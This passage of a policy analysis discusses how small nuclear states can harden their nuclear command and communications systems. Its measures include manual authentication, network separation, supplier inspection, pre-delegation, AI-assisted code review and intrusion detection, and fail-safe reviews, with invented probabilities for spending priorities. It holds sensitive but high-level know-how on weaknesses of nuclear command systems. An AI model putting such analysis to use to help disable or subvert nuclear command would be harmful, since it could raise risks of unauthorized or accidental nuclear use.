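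Old equipment is also slower and harder to maintain. Until 2019, the United States used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carries orders to its nuclear forces. By then, few technicians knew the system and spare parts were scarce. Simple machines can still be sabotaged through faulty parts, and they can wear out.

Smaller states can have crews authenticate orders by hand with sealed cards, as American crews do. This protects against forged orders even if an attacker controls the whole radio network, and it still works when a crew's computers have failed. The state has to print the cards, deliver them to every crew and replace a whole set if one goes missing. Checking by hand also takes time, which matters more to a state that plans to launch on warning than to one that can wait.

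Paper codes do not prevent blocking, and they are useless if a spy steals them or an intruder has already compromised the computer that generates them.

### Separate nuclear and conventional networks

Separating nuclear command networks from conventional ones stops malware aimed at an air-defence network from spreading to the nuclear force. It also gives an enemy in a conventional war less reason to attack the links that carry nuclear orders. But the state then has to build and staff two networks, and neither can serve as a backup for the other.

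Schneider argues that separating nuclear from conventional networks can also make a deliberate attack more tempting, so separation is most useful to a state that also has several routes for nuclear orders. A state that cannot afford two full networks could at least keep launch orders and codes off the shared one. Pakistan's new command for conventional missiles might make separation easier, but Pakistan has not said whether the command has its own radios and headquarters.

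### Suppliers, inspection and practice

A state can protect itself from sabotaged parts by making its own, hiding the purpose of its purchases, or taking apart a sample of what it buys before using the rest. Inspection works better against a saboteur who needs to disable a whole force than against one who wants to cause occasional failures. If 90% of the gyroscopes in a large batch are faulty, three chosen at random will almost certainly include a bad one. If only 5% are faulty, the chance of finding a bad one is 14%.

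Inspection works only if the inspectors can recognize the fault. They can test a gyroscope by weighing and spinning it, but a computer chip with a few altered circuits may pass every ordinary test. Most small nuclear states cannot make their own chips, and domestic factories still use foreign machine tools. Inspectors check software by comparing what is on a machine with a trusted copy, but this fails if the supplier's original was already malicious.

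Forces can prepare for attacks that these measures don't prevent by training without digital systems. In these exercises, staff switch off the main network and try to disperse the weapons and to pass and authenticate orders by hand. Schneider recommends planning for manual operation so that a damaged system loses capability gradually instead of failing all at once. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of fears about cyber attacks.

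Drills cost little compared with new equipment, but they take crews away from other work, and rivals may mistake a large one for war preparations. They also test only the failures their planners have thought of.

### Standing orders and limited pre-delegation

Leaders can decide in advance what should happen if every link fails. With a standing order, the leader makes the decision and a subordinate carries it out if certain conditions are met, as Britain's letters of last resort can require. Pre-delegation leaves the decision to the subordinate.

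Standing orders and delegated authority both defeat an attack that only blocks messages, and an attacker who knows about them has less reason to try one. A standing order keeps the decision with the leader, but it may be badly out of date. A subordinate with delegated authority can respond to what has happened, but may misjudge it or have private reasons for acting.

Negative control weakens as more people hold launch authority. Suppose each has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a severe crisis. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of 20 launcher commanders does so is about 2%, compared with 0.2% for two deputies at alternate headquarters. A shared mistake, such as taking a network failure for the start of a war, could lead many of the 20 to fire at once. Giving authority to one or two deputies therefore protects against the death of the leader with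 much less risk of a wrongful launch than giving it to every launcher commander, although an attacker might be able to cut off the deputies too.

The conditions for launching when leaders can't be reached matter as much as the number of people involved. An intruder can cut communications, so a safer rule would require physical evidence of nuclear explosions as well as a long silence. But a state could not rely on this rule if an enemy destroyed its weapons with conventional bombs.

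Both arrangements require a crew that can fire without further help. According to Schneider, accidental use is more likely when commanders have advance authority, forces are on alert, and warheads are already with the missiles or aircraft that would deliver them. A land-based force that stores its warheads separately would probably have to accept all three conditions for its crews to be able to fire independently. A submarine on patrol already has its weapons aboard and can wait days before acting, so giving it a standing order adds less risk.

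### AI as a defence

An owner can use AI to review its code, watch its networks and rehearse attacks. There is more evidence on code review than on the other two uses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's models looked for 1,829 already published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and missed about 190. The cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3% and missed about 342. An attacker with Mythos would therefore find at least 150 of the flaws that a defender with Opus would miss.

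Experience with Firefox suggests that repeated AI reviews help but have not yet found every flaw. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, Firefox's developer, said that each round with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of how well models find flaws. A state that searched its command software thoroughly with last year's model would probably need to search it again with a newer one.

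AI also lets a small staff review more code. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) describes how one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Some of the organizations with early access to Mythos reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been repaired, and it expects confirming flaws to become the bottleneck. A small nuclear state with few engineers who hold security clearances might reach that bottleneck quickly.

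Intrusion detection software learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. It may work well on a nuclear command network, because few people use the network and most messages follow a fixed pattern. But real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. If the software checked 10,000 events a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have to investigate about 3,650 false alarms a year, and perhaps no real intrusions. In a crisis, a false alarm could convince leaders that they were about to lose control of their weapons.

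The detection software could also become a target because it must monitor most of the network. Engineers can reduce that danger by sending it a copy of the traffic over a one-way link, so the software cannot alter anything on the network. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, specialists in military AI, told War on the Rocks that the United States is already adding AI to the cybersecurity of its NC3.

In an attack rehearsal, a state lets AI agents try to break into a copy of its system. The copy and the list of successful attacks would be very valuable to a spy, so the state would have to guard them as carefully as the real system.

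### Who can obtain the strongest models

Britain, France and India have the best-documented access to Anthropic's restricted cyber models. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a *Financial Times* report that listed all three among the countries with new partners in June 2026. The list did not include Israel or Pakistan, but it may have been incomplete. In November an Indian software company said it had gained access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). There is no public evidence that any of the six states has used Mythos on its nuclear command system.

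Organizations can now apply for three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The lowest level covers defensive work and normally takes two days to approve. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists Israel and Pakistan among the places where people can use its ordinary models, so applicants there may be eligible, but Anthropic might not approve a military applicant.

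North Korea is not on the list, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says that companies based there cannot use Anthropic's commercial services. The country's best option is probably a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best downloadable model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI found earlier that year, the leading models could handle tasks about two to three times as long as GLM-5.2 can.

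CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found in joint tests with AISI that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed well below the newest models with strong cyber skills. Running a large model also requires many advanced chips, which North Korea would have to smuggle or obtain from a friendly state.

### A supplier in the state one fears

Foreign users can lose access to an American model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend* says that India had reportedly gained access days before.

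The US government lifted the restrictions within three weeks. But it first restored access for a group of trusted American organizations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An American official told Axios that the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its national security systems (*Scoop*, 2026). In a future emergency, American agencies might again get the best defensive tools before anybody else.

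A state that used the model only to review code would suffer limited damage if it lost access, because it would keep the repairs it had already made. The damage would be much greater if a state relied on the supplier for intrusion detection and lost it during a crisis.

A supplier may also learn too much about a customer's systems, because the customer has to send its code to someone else's computers for a remote model to examine it. Anthropic normally keeps data from customers in its cyber programme so that it can look for misuse, though it grants some exemptions. Chatham House adds that the company's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos against foreign targets. There is no public evidence that Anthropic passes customers' code to the agency, but a foreign nuclear command could not be sure that it never would.

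These dangers differ between states. Britain has little reason to fear an American attack, so its main risk is losing access. North Korea fears the United States above all and would be foolish to send its launch software there even if it could. India might have similar worries about a service run from China.

Downloaded models avoid much of the problem. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that users can run them privately, send no data back and keep them even if the developer objects. A hidden fault could still make such a model overlook certain flaws, so a cautious state would compare results from models made in different countries. It could also use the strongest foreign service to check the commercial software in its network, since that software is not secret, and check its own code only with a model it runs itself.

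France is the only one of the six whose armed forces are known to have a broad agreement with a leading domestic AI company, Mistral AI. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, whose military division designs France's warheads. The models will run on French infrastructure. Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch cites the June cut-off as a reason for Europe to build its own AI, in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cut-off supports his point. It is not publicly known whether France will use Mistral's models on its nuclear command system, or how well they find flaws.

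### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) campaigns for every nuclear state to regularly review its own weapons and command system. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes these reviews as a search for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. Typical safeguards include coded locks, physical safety switches and rules that prevent any one person from launching a weapon alone. A state can hold a review without negotiating with anyone or publishing the results.

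A fail-safe review can cover nuclear policy, procedures, command systems and weapon design, according to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). NTI recommended that the latest American review be independent, with access to classified information and advice from scientists and private companies. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that reviewers also need to look at AI outside the command system, such as in intelligence analysis. She warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that a system behaves as its designers intended or that tests can show it is safe.

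According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), only the United States is known to have held comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent commission carried out the first between 1990 and 1992, and Congress ordered a second in legislation for 2022. The second review ended in 2024 and, according to NTI, covered all American nuclear systems.

The first review had to consider whether the forces could both carry out a valid order and prevent an invalid one. Berghofer connects the review to the coded locks that the Navy later added to its submarine missiles. Such locks make crews depend on receiving a message, so a small state that copied them without also protecting its communication links could make its deterrent easier to disable.

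Britain has a permanent team inside the Ministry of Defence that looks for weaknesses in its nuclear force, and the United States reviews the British arrangements every year. British officials told NTI in 2024 that these measures were enough for a country with only one nuclear weapon system, and they opposed an American-style independent review. They accepted that outsiders could, in theory, check the internal team's work. Such a check seems worth having, because a permanent team may come to share the assumptions of the people it inspects, and the United States, which carries out the yearly review, also supplies Britain's missiles.

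France has written its safeguards into its defence code. They separate the people responsible for keeping the weapons secure from those who would carry out a launch, and the government reports to parliament on the safeguards. Indian and Pakistani officials and experts have attended workshops on fail-safe reviews, but neither country is known to have carried out a review. There is no public sign of one in Israel or North Korea either.

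### Promises not to attack

Two rivals could promise not to attack each other's NC3. Smaller states would gain most from such a promise because they have fewer backups. A stronger state might agree in order to reduce the danger of an unintended nuclear war, but it would give up a possible advantage.

A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial model. Each state promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations, and the two have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but not command posts. Extending the lists to NC3 would be risky, since a list of secret bunkers and radio stations would help an attacker if either state broke its promise.

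In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement between smaller states would give a government that found malware a reason to call its rival before acting on the discovery.

Nobody can verify a ban on cyberattacks the way inspectors count missiles. A state would have to open its most secret networks to show that they contained no malware, and its rival would have to reveal its cyber tools to show that none could be used to attack those networks. Most violations would stay hidden until somebody used the malware or tools. A ban on all intrusions would be a little easier to verify, because defenders would not have to work out whether an intruder was spying or preparing an attack. But they would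 still have to identify the intruder, and spy agencies would be reluctant to give up the intelligence that intrusions provide.

A promise not to attack nuclear networks could also protect conventional forces that use them, which might tempt a state to put both kinds of forces on the same network on purpose. The promise would therefore work best between states that had already separated their nuclear and conventional networks.

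The nearest recent statement by major powers is much narrower. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the statement does not forbid either side from hacking the systems those humans rely on. A promise not to hack these systems could be useful even without verification, if it led commanders to remove NC3 from their target lists and made an attack more politically damaging for the attacker. A small state should still not drop any protection because of such a promise.

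### What two different forces should buy first

The example below compares a state that has a single missile submarine on patrol with one that has 20 mobile launchers whose warheads are in storage. Neither has taken any of the measures above. The example uses invented probabilities to show why the two states should spend their money differently.

The submarine force can retaliate if the boat survives (95%), the crew has an order it is authorized to carry out (90%), and the launch equipment works (90%). If these are independent, the chance of retaliation is 77%. The land force has to get its warheads out of storage (85%), send a launch order (70%), and have launch equipment without a fatal shared flaw (80%). Under the same assumption, its chance is 48%. Buying 20 more identical launchers would not change that, because any one of these failures would stop the whole force.

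| Purchase | One submarine | Chance of retaliation | 20 mobile launchers | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77% | | 48% |
| First | Standing order | 84% | Second route for orders | 64% |
| Second | Inspection in port | 90% | Practice in dispersing by hand | 71% |
| Third | Different radio route | 91% | Second type of launch equipment | 86% |

The submarine force should start with a standing order, which costs almost nothing and still works in a communications blackout. In the example, it raises the chance that the crew has an order to 98%, from 90%. The next step should be a thorough inspection of the launch equipment before each patrol, by people who do not work for the supplier. This raises the equipment's reliability to 97%. Sending a second identical submarine to sea instead of inspecting the equipment would cost billions of dollars and give an overall chance of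 88%, slightly less than inspection does.

A different radio route adds only one percentage point, but it also improves negative control. A crew that can still hear its government is less likely to wrongly conclude that the government is gone and open the standing order.

The land force should first buy a second way of sending orders that shares no computers or encryption devices with the first. If this backup works 80% of the time when the main route fails, the chance of getting an order through rises from 70% to 94%. Practice comes second because it is cheap. Crews who can collect warheads and disperse using paper orders are harder to stop early in a crisis. In this example, drills raise their chance of collecting the warheads and dispersing to an assumed 95%.

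The third and most expensive purchase is different electronics for half the launchers, so that a flaw in one type could not stop them all. If each type had an independent 20% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of both having one would be 4%. The state would have to train two sets of technicians and keep two stocks of spare parts, but it would not have to give 20 commanders the authority to start a nuclear war.
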